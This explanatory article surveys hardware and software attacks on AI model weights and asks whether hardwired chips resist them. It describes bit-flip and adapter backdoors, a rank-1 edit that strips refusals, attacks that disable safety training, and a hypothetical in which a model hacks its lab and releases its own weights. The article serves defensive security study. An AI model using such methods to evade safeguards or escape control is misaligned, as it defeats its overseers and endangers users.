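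For a decade, Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory, were a problem for ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use one on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight flippable bits in the part of the memory they tested. In their attack, the victim and the attacker take turns on the same GPU, as customers of some cloud services do, and the attacker arranges for the victim's weights to be stored where a bit can be flipped.

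Flipping a single bit could wipe out nearly all the accuracy of each of five image classifiers. In the worst case, ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. The researchers made up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but on average they needed only eight to cause a near-total loss. Flips in the fraction instead of the top exponent bit made almost no difference, as the arithmetic predicts.

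The attack relied on error correction in memory being turned off. It failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the eight bits it could flip fell in a useful position. The team also found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, but they warn that its built-in error correction may have hidden some.

Three much stronger attacks followed around the beginning of April 2026: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060. All three attacks used the flips to corrupt the tables that control which program may use which part of GPU memory. The attacker's program can then read and write other programs' memory directly, so the attacker no longer needs lucky flips in the weights.

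*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced far more flips, about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Its highest count, about 378,000 on an A5000, is close to what the best attacks achieve on ordinary computer memory. All four cards in the study use GDDR6, the type of DRAM found in workstation GPUs, so the results don't carry over directly to the HBM in the largest AI servers.

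### From wrecking a model to steering it

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than a model that answers at random, because random answers soon attract attention. Bit flips can plant a backdoor after training. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports the first such attack carried out from start to finish on real hardware, against an image classifier.

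The OneFlip attack plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit in a model's weights. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, assume an attacker who knows the weights, has a few normal inputs and can run a program on the same machine. The attacker picks a bit to flip, then designs a faint image pattern that makes the altered weight dominate. They tested the attack on four standard image datasets and several network designs, including a vision transformer. Images with the pattern produced the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06%.

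OneFlip works on 32-bit weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SoleFlip, which does the same for quantised models.

These success rates are probably too optimistic for a real machine. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that Rowhammer rarely flips only the bit an attacker wants. Nearby bits flip too, and one of them may break the model and reveal the attack. Each memory chip has its own weak cells, so a backdoor that works on one machine may fail on the next. According to *ROBBIN*, earlier papers typically report one favourable outcome on one device. *BridgeHammer* (2026) deals with this by first recording which bits a particular machine's memory will flip, then building the backdoor out of those.

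Language models are vulnerable too, despite their billions of weights. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) made models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families score below chance on two benchmarks by flipping one bit in each model. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large values would have missed it. *TFL* (2026) describes two other attacks on language models. PrisonBreak disables safety training with fewer than 25 flips, and SilentStriker makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language. PrisonBreak has much the same result as Qi's fine-tuning, but it doesn't require access to the weight file or the training service.

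### Why mask ROM is not a target

Rowhammer works by repeatedly reading one row of memory until charge drains from the next. Mask ROM stores its bits as the presence or absence of connections, which repeated reads don't change. There is no known way for Rowhammer to work on a hardwired language model, though nobody has published a test. A fault can still make the chip briefly misread a bit without changing the stored bit.

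A processor that keeps all its weights in SRAM should also be immune to Rowhammer, because SRAM holds each bit with transistors that keep reinforcing it, not with a charge that fades. But software can still overwrite those weights with ordinary writes.

Attackers can also target the code that runs a model instead of its weights. GPUBreach altered one instruction in a mathematical library that the GPU uses for matrix multiplication, which cut accuracy from 80% to 0% without changing any weights, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack, Frameflip, that also flips a bit in this code. Frameflip evaded all known defences because they monitor the model and not the code.

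Li's chip and the HNLPU do their arithmetic in hardwired circuits, so they have no multiplication library to corrupt. But a host computer still runs its software from DRAM, and in Li's design a bit flip there could do as much harm as a flip in the weights.

### Could cheaper defences do the same job?

Most of the attacks above have a conventional remedy that costs far less than a custom chip.

A digital signature lets a server detect a replaced or edited file. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before loading the file, the server recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models in April 2025. If the real developer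 of GPT-J had signed it, anyone who checked for the signature would have detected Mithril's altered version.

Signing fails if the attacker steals the key or tampers with the program that does the checking. It also doesn't detect changes to the weights after they reach memory. A server can catch some of these changes by repeating the hash while the model runs. For a single user, reading all the weights once takes about as much memory traffic as generating one token. At 20 tokens a second, a check every minute would add less than 0.1% to memory traffic, plus the work of hashing. A flipped bit could then do harm for a minute at most, but an intruder who controls the server can switch the check off.

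Le Merrer and Trédan note that remote users can't run such a check because it requires direct access to the weights. They propose sending the model test inputs whose answers are likely to change if someone has altered it. If each input has a chance *p* of revealing the change, the probability that *s* independent inputs catch it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup>. Reaching 99% confidence takes seven inputs if *p* is one half, but about 460 if *p* is 1%. A good backdoor keeps *p* very low because it changes almost none of the model's answers to normal inputs.

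Error-correcting memory (ECC) is the standard defense against bit flips. NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer, and it would have stopped GPUHammer. On the workstation GPUs in these studies, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two, but three can go undetected or cause a false repair. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3–10% and reduced its usable memory by about 6.5%.

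Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't fully stop the GPUThor attack. Besides many single-bit flips, the researchers found 387 places where two bits flipped together and two places where three did. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one put the card out of action until it was reset. The researchers also gained higher privileges with ECC on, partly because the GPU keeps working for about ten milliseconds after it detects a double error. ECC offers no protection against someone with write access, because the memory controller calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes, including a backdoored weight.

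Confidential computing covers much more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine on the main processor and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected zone to the GPU. The server's operating system can't read or alter anything in that zone, including the weights. Before sending any data, the customer can check the attestation, which includes a measurement of the software. If the measured software checks the signature on the weight file, the attestation is good evidence that the right model is running. NVIDIA's scheme also gives each customer whole GPUs, so a GPUHammer attacker can't share the victim's card.

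Physical attacks can defeat attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe *TEE.fail*, an attack disclosed in October 2025 that uses a device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Intel's memory encryption always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same output. By watching for repeats, they recovered the key that certifies a machine's attestations, even though the machine had fully up-to-date, trusted status. With that key, they could run programs without protection and still pass attestation. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

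The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The threat therefore comes mainly from a dishonest operator or a data-centre insider. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. WireTap, a related attack on older memory, appeared a month earlier and cost about the same, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

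Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys.

The table compares these defences with hardwiring. It covers only changes to the base weights.

| Defence | Altered weight file | Intruder overwrites weights in memory | Rowhammer | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
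| Signature checked at loading | Stops it | No effect | No effect | The attacker gets the signing key or disables the check |
| Repeated hash of memory | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it after the flip | The attacker disables the check |
| Error-correcting memory | No effect | No effect | Repairs single flips and detects double ones | Three or more bits flip together, or the attacker exploits a double error |
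| Confidential computing | Stops it if the measured software checks the file | Stops software outside the protected zone | Keeps other customers off the GPU | The attacker extracts an attestation key or breaks the protected zone |
| Hardwired base weights | Stops it after manufacture | No write path | No stored charge to disturb | The file was already bad at tape-out, or someone swaps the chip |

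### What fixed weights add

Hardwiring adds little protection against Rowhammer if the operator already uses signed files and ECC memory and doesn't share the GPU with strangers. All the Rowhammer attacks described here took place in laboratories, and most of those on GPUs require the attacker to run programs on the victim's card.

Fixing the weights in ROM helps more against an attacker who has already taken over the server. Each conventional defence depends on a program or a secret key that the attacker may be able to reach. The ROM depends on neither, so even months of full control over the host won't let the attacker change the base matrices.

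Fixed weights also make it easier to recover from a break-in. After its own break-in, Hugging Face had to find out whether anyone had altered the models it hosts. An operator with ordinary servers can reload the weights from a trusted copy, but may never learn which weights produced last month's answers. An operator with a hardwired chip doesn't have to ask this about the base weights, but still has to examine the host, the firmware and any adapters.

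Fixing the weights doesn't slow the chip down, whereas ECC slows the A6000. It also protects the model when the attacker knows every weight. Progressive bit search and OneFlip both start from a full copy of the model, but they then have to change a stored weight, which the chip doesn't allow.

A chip gets this benefit only for the numbers its maker fixed. The HNLPU and Li's design leave the embeddings writable, and embeddings are a good place for a backdoor. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in text classifiers by changing the embedding of a single word. An attacker could try the same on either design without changing any matrix in the silicon. A buyer who wants protection from tampering should therefore ask for the embeddings to be in ROM too, or at least for the chip to check them against a fingerprint stored in ROM.

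## Can behaviour be changed while the base weights stay fixed?

An attacker who can't alter the weights on a hardwired chip may still be able to alter what the system does with them. A layer always multiplies its input *x* by the same weights *W*, but other parts of the system supply *x*, may add something to the product *Wx*, and turn the final result into words. Every design described so far leaves at least one of those parts writable.

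### How much can an adapter change?

A chip that supports adapters adds *B*(*Ax*) to the fixed product *Wx*. The next step receives exactly what it would have received if somebody had replaced the base matrix with

$$W' = W + BA$$

An adapter's rank is the number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*. The earlier example, with 131,072 adapter numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, has rank 16. Rank-16 adapters on every matrix in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B would contain about 42 million numbers, or 0.5% of the model.

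So few numbers can't produce every possible *W'*, but they can produce any change whose rank is 16 or less. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all its columns by scaling and adding. If the desired change *D* has rank 16, then 16 columns are enough to build all 4,096 columns of *D*. Place those 16 side by side to form *B*. Each column of *D* now has a recipe of 16 multipliers, and the recipes form the columns of *A*. Multiplying *B* by *A* rebuilds *D* exactly. A small example with rank 1 is

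$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&6\\1&2&3\\3&6&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

A rank-16 adapter can only approximate a change of higher rank. An adapter that could match every possible change to *W* exactly would need rank 4,096 and twice as many numbers as *W*, so a small adapter memory could not hold a completely different model.

But harmful changes can have very low rank. The edits by Meng and colleagues, which each change a single fact, have rank 1, so an adapter could reproduce one on a matrix of this size with 8,192 numbers.

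Removing a model's refusals might not take much more. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, measure a "refusal direction" at each layer by taking the average activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$W' = W - r\,r^{T}W$$

removes it from the matrix's output, because *r*<sup>T</sup>*W'x* is zero for every *x*. This change also has rank 1, with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*<sup>T</sup>*W*. An attacker could try it on all the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B that pass results on to later layers, using fewer than a million numbers in total.

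### Backdoored adapters

Huo and colleagues made malicious adapters so that they could study how to clean them up. They kept the base weights fixed and trained rank-32 adapters on school maths problems for three open models, including the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. Across five kinds of trigger, harmful requests that contained the trigger succeeded 73.7% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The adapted model still solved 70.6% of the maths problems, so a user who tested it on maths would have had no reason to suspect the backdoor.

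Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter that trains Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to flag prompts that try to hijack a language model. Lelle put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of 25 hijacking attempts, labelled them harmless and added them to 546 clean training examples. After training, the phrase got all 60 hijacking attempts in the test set past the filter. Accuracy on normal prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poisoned examples. Ten poisoned examples had no effect, but a larger model with seven billion weights needed only about 15.

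Lelle assumes that the attacker can't modify the base model, as with a hardwired chip, but both studies ran on ordinary hardware. The HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights differ from those Meta published, so an adapter made for the published model might work less well on the chip. An attacker would do better to train the adapter on a copy of the quantised model.

Attackers don't necessarily have to train an adapter from scratch. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents a way to plant a backdoor in an existing adapter without its original training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes LoRATK, in which the attacker trains one malicious adapter and merges it with many useful ones. The merging is simple, because two adapters add up to a larger one:

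$$W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = W + \begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The merged adapters still do their advertised jobs, so people may install them willingly.

### Which adapters should a chip accept?

A chip with no adapter memory can't load a bad adapter. The HNLPU and Li's chip currently have no such memory. A maker that leaves it out gives up customisation and perhaps repairs too. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using adapters to correct manufacturing defects and errors in the base model, so without them a maker might have to throw away more chips.

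Adapters also need memory. TOM has 498.5 megabytes of ROM and 37.5 megabytes of SRAM, and the adapters share the SRAM with the KV cache. The listed configuration assigns all of the SRAM to the cache, so using an adapter requires either more memory or a shorter text. Guan and colleagues found the overhead acceptable in simulation. It was mostly SRAM area and power, with a modest slowdown.

A chip that accepts adapters could require them to be signed. The maker would put a public key in ROM, and a small circuit would check each adapter against it before allowing writes to the adapter memory. The memory would have to lock again after loading, or an intruder could load a signed adapter and then overwrite it. The circuit should add little to a chip that holds billions of weights, but somebody has to guard the signing key, and customers have to wait for approval of every adapter. Checking a signature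 also doesn't reveal what an adapter does. If the key holder signs adapters from a public hub after only a quick accuracy test, backdoored ones like Lelle's will get through.

Bajic says the HC1 supports fine-tuning through adapters, but his announcement doesn't mention signatures or any limit on who may load an adapter. *AI baked into silicon* judges that removing the HC1's guardrails through this memory would be harder than fine-tuning an open model, though possible for an actor with resources. It expects any working method to spread. That may overestimate the difficulty for someone who runs the card, who may not have to hack anything because loading an adapter is a normal function of the product.

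Limiting adapter size helps somewhat. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's attack worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. The lower rank hardly changed accuracy on normal prompts in that task. But a backdoor that works 52.8% of the time is still serious, and an attacker could probably raise that rate with more poisoned examples.

A chip could also restrict which matrices accept adapters. Lelle replaced internal values at chosen points and traced the backdoor mainly to the feed-forward step in the middle and later layers. Interfering with the output of *W*<sub>2</sub> there cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%, while interfering with the attention values made little difference. A chip that accepts adapters only on its attention matrices might therefore be harder to backdoor. However, Lelle's adapters covered both attention and feed-forward matrices,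 and an attacker who knew about the restriction would train the backdoor using attention adapters alone.

The operator can screen adapters for backdoors before loading them. Lelle's behavioural test adds many different phrases to the start of prompts and checks for unusual changes in the answers. On 34 adapters, it separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. A second test, which examined only the adapter's weights, separated them perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model but did little better than chance on the 7-billion-weight one.

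Repair is less reliable than screening. Huo and colleagues add vectors based on the base model's refusal direction to the activations in the last eight layers. This lowered the backdoors' success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 73.7% to 40.2%, while none of three earlier defences got it below 71%. The method requires access to the activations between layers, which a chip that runs the whole model internally may not offer.

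### Swapping words on the way in

For each token, the HNLPU fetches a row of 2,880 numbers from the embedding table in its HBM, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. If an attacker swaps two rows, the chip reads one word as the other.

Suppose the attacker swaps the entries for "allow" and "deny". A company's instruction to deny refunds above $500 then reaches the first layer as an instruction to allow them. At two bytes per number, the swap rewrites less than 12 kilobytes, and every hardwired matrix still works correctly. Vocabularies usually have separate entries for a word when it is capitalised or follows a space, so a careful attacker would swap several pairs. This attack is an inference from the design. The paper doesn't discuss it, and no HNLPU exists to test it on.

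HBM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the system has to reload the table from a stored copy at every start. An attacker could alter that copy without touching the running chip. Error-correcting memory wouldn't help, because it only corrects errors that arise after the table is loaded.

Moving the table into ROM would fix this with a modest amount of extra hardware, since embeddings make up only about 2% of a model like Llama-2-7B. But software outside the HNLPU would still use a dictionary file to turn text into token numbers. Exchanging the numbers for "allow" and "deny" in that file has the same effect on the input as exchanging their rows in the table. To prevent this, the maker would have to put the dictionary and the text-splitting circuit on the chip as well, or the operator would have to protect the host software by conventional means.

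### Corrupting the KV cache

The KV cache holds the model's record of the text so far, and changing it can redirect attention without changing any weights. In a simplified case, two earlier tokens have cached values of 2 and 10. If the current query matches the first key much better, attention might give the tokens shares of 0.9 and 0.1, for a result of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. An attacker who swaps the two keys but leaves the values alone reverses the shares. The result becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, and the model now draws mostly on the wrong token.

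An attacker with write access could also replace whole sections of the cache with entries computed from a different text. The model would then generate output as if that text were its input. The damage normally ends when the system clears the cache at the end of a conversation. But many services compute the cache for their standard instructions once and reuse it for every customer, so corruption in that shared cache would last much longer.

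How easily someone could edit the cache depends on where it is stored. The HC1 and TOM keep it in SRAM on the chip, so an intruder would need a flaw in the firmware or interface to write to it. The HNLPU moves entries to HBM when its SRAM fills up, which exposes long texts more than short ones. In Li's design the whole cache is in the host's ordinary memory, where anyone with control of the host can edit it.

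### When the host does part of the thinking

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture also has the host compute attention, and the chip cannot check the results it gets back. A compromised host could add a fixed vector to those results at every layer to make the model more or less likely to refuse. Huo and colleagues use a similar method for defence.

The host could even imitate an adapter that the chip was never designed to accept. The queries, keys and values it receives are the input *x* multiplied by fixed matrices. The host could multiply them again by two small matrices of its own and add the result to the attention output. Leaving adapter memory off the chip therefore gives little protection if the host handles attention.

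Then there is the choice of words, for which the host turns the chip's scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the only two possible tokens are "yes", with a score of 3, and "no", with a score of 1, the model outputs "yes" 88% of the time. Adding 4 to the score for "no" makes the model output "no" 88% of the time. The host could limit this change to certain customers or topics. Li's threat model covers the theft of weights but not a hostile host.

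The remedy is to compute attention and choose tokens on the chip, as the HNLPU does. In its layout, the cache memory takes up 136 of each chip's 827 square millimetres, and the unit that computes attention and chooses tokens takes up another 28. Together they occupy about a fifth of the chip, and long texts also require HBM.

Li suggests a cheaper upgrade, with 256 megabytes of memory on the chip for about $8 a unit, and expects it to hold 2,048 tokens. But by Li's count each token needs 512 kilobytes, so it would hold only 512 tokens unless the cache were compressed to a quarter of its size. Li's area figure also assumes embedded DRAM. At the SRAM density given elsewhere in the paper, 256 megabytes would take more than 600 square millimetres, which is larger than the entire chip Li proposes for a model with 1.1 billion weights.

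Even when the chip computes attention, a hostile host that delivers the answer to the user can replace it with a different one. On-chip attention is most valuable when the chip can also sign its output, so that the user can tell whether anyone has altered it.

### Prompts, scale factors and firmware

The simplest way to change the model's behaviour is to edit the system prompt, the text that an operator places before each user's message. It might tell the model to act as a bank's assistant and never give out account numbers. Because the prompt is ordinary text in a file, an intruder can change the model's behaviour by adding a sentence, without knowing the weights. A maker could fix the prompt in ROM, but then even correcting a phone number would require new chips. A signed prompt is more practical, provided something other than the compromised host checks the signature.

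The scale factors of a quantised model are another small set of influential numbers, because each one multiplies a whole group of weights. If three weights are stored as 5, −3 and 2 with a factor of 0.02, they stand for 0.1, −0.06 and 0.04. Changing the factor to −0.02 reverses the sign of all three. Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, list these factors among the single points of failure in ordinary language-model accelerators. If a hardwired chip kept them in writable registers, anyone able to write to those registers could change the effective weights while the stored ones stayed the same. Public descriptions of the HC1 don't explain where its scale factors are.

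Firmware may control several of these parts. A malicious version could load an unsigned adapter, skip a check on the embeddings or send the user's text elsewhere. Most devices defend against this with secure boot, in which a small program in ROM checks the firmware's signature at every start. The weak points are again the signing key and any mistake in the checking program, which nobody can patch because it is in ROM.

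The table shows how long each change would last and what it would cost to prevent. The durations are inferences from the designs.

| What the attacker changes | How long the change lasts | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Until someone reloads a clean one | No adapter memory, or a signature check on the chip | No customisation, or a key to guard and slower releases |
| Embedding table | Until a clean reload; through restarts if the stored copy is bad | Table in ROM | About 2% more ROM for a model like Llama-2-7B |
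| Text-to-token dictionary | Until someone restores the file | Signed host software | Low, but fails if the intruder controls the check |
| KV cache | Usually one conversation; longer for reused instructions | Cache and attention on the chip | About a fifth of the chip in the HNLPU |
| Activations or choice of token | As long as the attacker controls the host | Attention and token choice on the chip | Included in the figure above |
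| System prompt | Until someone restores it | Signature checked outside the host | An approval step for every edit |
| Firmware | Possibly through every restart | Secure boot | A key to guard; errors in the boot program are permanent |

### Faults that last an instant

The attacks so far change something that the system stores. Fault injection disturbs the computation itself, and the stored weight stays correct.

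A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, small memory cells called registers capture the results of the logic in front of them. The results have to arrive in time:

$$T_{\text{clock}} \ge t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

*T*<sub>clock</sub> is the time between ticks, *t*<sub>logic</sub> is how long the signals take to pass through the logic, and *t*<sub>setup</sub> is how long the result must hold steady before the register can capture it. The HNLPU's layout runs at one billion ticks a second, so *T*<sub>clock</sub> is one nanosecond. Suppose the slowest path takes 0.9 nanoseconds and the setup time is 0.05, for a total of 0.95, which fits within *T*<sub>clock</sub>. If a dip in supply voltage slows the logic by a tenth, the total rises to 1.04 nanoseconds, and the register captures an unfinished result. A clock glitch causes the same error by making one tick come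 early.

Laser light frees electric charge in the silicon and can briefly switch a transistor, so an attacker can target one part of the circuit. An electromagnetic pulse has a similar effect over a larger area by inducing currents in the wires. In a mask-ROM chip, either might make the circuit read the weight 5 (0101) as 1 (0001) for one tick, but the next read gives 5 again.

According to Das and colleagues, voltage dips and timing faults on conventional accelerators can affect the loading of weights, the on-chip buffers, the arithmetic and the control logic. Hardwiring the weights removes the first target, which matters because a fault during loading leaves a wrong weight in memory until the next reload. The buffers, arithmetic and control logic remain exposed. Das and colleagues summarise earlier attacks without reporting success rates and ran no tests of their own, so their paper doesn't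 show how well an attacker could control the result. Causing a fault that produces nonsense is much easier than causing one that produces a chosen answer.

Altering one particular calculation would be difficult on a fast chip because the attacker would need precise timing. The HC1 generates a token in about 59 microseconds, which leaves less than two microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers, and the attacker would have to hit the right moment within that time.

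The effects of a fault can outlast it, however. If a fault changes one word of the answer, the model generates the rest from text that includes that word, so a missing "not" in the first sentence may change everything after it. The keys and values computed during the fault also stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation. Das and colleagues warn that small numerical errors in a language model can grow into large differences in meaning in this way.

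A well-placed fault could also have a permanent effect by defeating a security check. When the chip compares an adapter's signature with the expected value, the result depends on a few bits in the control logic. An attacker who disturbs the chip at that moment may get it to accept a bad adapter, which then stays loaded after the fault has passed. This is probably a better use of a fault than trying to control the results of billions of multiplications.

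Most fault injection requires physical access. A laser needs a clear path to the silicon, which means opening the package, and clock and voltage glitches usually involve attaching equipment to the board. Fault injection is therefore mainly a threat to chips in consumer devices and to chips in data centres with dishonest staff. Das and colleagues mention one remote method, in which a program or circuit draws so much power that it lowers the voltage for others on the same hardware. Users of an HC1 service send only text, so they have little opportunity to do this. But if the card's firmware lets the host set the chip's voltage or clock speed, an intruder on the host might be able to cause faults remotely.

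### Detecting faults

The obvious way to detect induced faults is to run every calculation twice and compare the results. A digital circuit should give identical results if both runs start from the same numbers, including any random number used to pick the token. This halves the speed, which would make most AI systems too slow, but a hardwired chip would still be fast. At half its present rate, the HC1 would produce about 8,500 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 600 for Groq's fast conventional chip, according to *AI baked into silicon*. Energy use per token would roughly double. An attacker could still escape detection by causing exactly the same fault in both runs, but that requires much more precision.

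Duplicating the circuit instead of running the computation twice would keep the speed but double the area, which is hardly possible on chips already close to the maximum printable size. The HNLPU's designers plan some redundancy, but mainly so that they can use more of the chips they manufacture.

Glitch detectors are small sensors that watch the voltage or the delay along a test path and stop the chip if either leaves its normal range. Das and colleagues propose building such monitors from an embedded FPGA, a block of reconfigurable logic inside an otherwise fixed chip. The FPGA could watch timing, voltage and the order of operations, and check the integrity of scale factors. The owner could later reprogram it to deal with new attacks. Das and colleagues rate this option high for security and medium for both hardware cost and loss of performance, and class it as research rather than a mature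 technique. If the thresholds are too strict, harmless fluctuations will set off the alarm.

Adding an embedded FPGA to a hardwired model also reintroduces a part that an attacker can rewrite. If the FPGA's logic can halt the chip or reroute its signals, whoever controls its configuration has a good deal of control over the model. Das and colleagues assume that the reconfigurable part is trustworthy and encrypt its configuration with a key unique to each chip. The key comes from tiny manufacturing differences, such as those that determine whether each SRAM cell tends to start up as 0 or 1. They rate this encryption as mature and cheap. Adding the FPGA seems a reasonable trade if it can only raise an alarm, but a riskier one if it can change the data passing through the model.

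### Rewiring a finished chip

Changing a hardwired weight after manufacture is possible but very laborious. A focused ion beam fires charged atoms at a chip and can cut away material a few dozen nanometres at a time. With a suitable gas, it can also deposit metal to join two wires. Unlike a glitch, such an edit is permanent. Chip companies use focused ion beams to test repairs on faulty prototypes.

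The HNLPU would, in principle, be a fairly convenient target. Each weight is a wire that runs to one of 16 regions, so cutting the wire to the region for 3 and joining it to the region for 6 doubles that weight. Every neuron has 512 spare places where a moved wire could go. The wires are also in upper metal layers, whose 40–45 nanometre features would be easier to edit than the finer ones in the lowest layers. Even so, the attacker would have to reach the right wire without damaging its neighbours, and then get the chip working again.

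Editing a whole matrix this way is infeasible because it contains millions of wires. But some attacks need only a few changes. Rakin and colleagues, for example, ruined a small image classifier by flipping a dozen or fewer bits. It is unknown whether a dozen edits could do anything useful to a language model with billions of low-precision weights.

Li estimates that an ion beam, an electron microscope and the related equipment cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. Those figures are for reading a chip, but editing one requires similar machines and a detailed map of the wiring, and would alter only that chip. An attacker who could remove a chip, edit it and return it unnoticed could more easily replace it with a different one.

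## Can the weights be copied without opening the chip?

A thief may be able to copy a hardwired model's weights without photographing the silicon. The weights also exist in files, and a working chip leaks information about them through its outputs, power use and electromagnetic emissions.

### Could a model copy itself out?

Some people who work on AI safety worry about self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. The boldest claim for hardwired chips is that they could cut this risk to near zero. Proponents argue that if developers ran deployed models only on such chips, the weights wouldn't exist in digital form on any machine the model runs on. Critics reply that this would block one way for a model to copy its weights but not others.

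The claim is mostly right about the chip, which takes in text and produces text without outputting the weights. But the maker must leave no other way to read them. Factories commonly test read-only memory by reading it back or computing a checksum of its contents. If the circuit for that test still worked after the chip shipped, the host might use it to dump the whole model. Bajic's announcement of the HC1 doesn't cover testing.

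The claim is much weaker for copies of the weights outside the chip. The weights also exist in the files saved during training, the quantised version, the chip layout and the mask data. A developer has good reason to keep at least one of these, because it needs the weights to train adapters, investigate faults and prepare a re-spin. An AI agent that runs on a hardwired chip but can use a computer might break into the network that stores the files, as a human intruder would.

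A model's weights can also be copied before the chip is made. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, imagines a model escaping while a laboratory is testing it internally. The model hacks the internal network, uploads its own weights and announces them as the first release of a made-up company. Hosting firms then rush to run it, which provides the perhaps 20 or 30 of the latest GPUs that a frontier model needs. Goedecke thinks the hardest step is getting hold of the weights, because the files are very large and laboratories guard them closely. Hardwired chips would not prevent this escape, because the laboratory would finish testing the model on GPUs before paying for masks.

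Hardwiring would still reduce the number of places the weights could be stolen from. The developer could keep one or two copies on machines with no network connection, and an agent that took over a production server would find no weight file there. This would also improve protection against human thieves, provided the developer removed the other copies.

### Reading weights through the interface

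A chip with no read path can still reveal its weights if someone can choose the numbers that go in and see the numbers that come out. Suppose a chip computes *y* = *Wx* with a secret matrix. The attacker sends in a list with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, known as a unit vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&5\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

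Each answer is one column of the matrix. A matrix with *d* columns therefore takes *d* queries to read completely.

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture appears to allow some of its weights to be copied without opening the chip. The host supplies the input to the first layer and gets back the keys and values, which are that input multiplied by two hardwired matrices. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from Li's description, and nobody has built the chip or tried the attack. In Llama-2-7B the input has 4,096 numbers, so sending 4,096 inputs would expose both matrices. At 20 tokens per second, this would take just under three and a half minutes and yield about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. The host also needs the attention queries, which would expose a third matrix and bring the total to 0.7%.

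The attack could be even faster, because an attacker can skip the host's slow attention calculations. Li estimates that the chip itself needs only 64 microseconds per token, so 4,096 queries might take less than a second. Rounding in the outputs would cause some errors, but each 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so even a rough reading usually identifies the right one. Li estimates that extracting a model would cost more than $50,000, but assumes that the attacker has to photograph the silicon.

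The later layers are harder because the feed-forward step isn't linear. In a linear step, the response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of the responses to each, which is why unit vectors work. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, isn't linear. Given 3 and −2 separately, it returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but given their sum, 1, it returns 1. To read the second layer's matrices with unit vectors, the attacker would have to find an input that the first feed-forward step turns into a unit vector, without knowing any of that step's weights.

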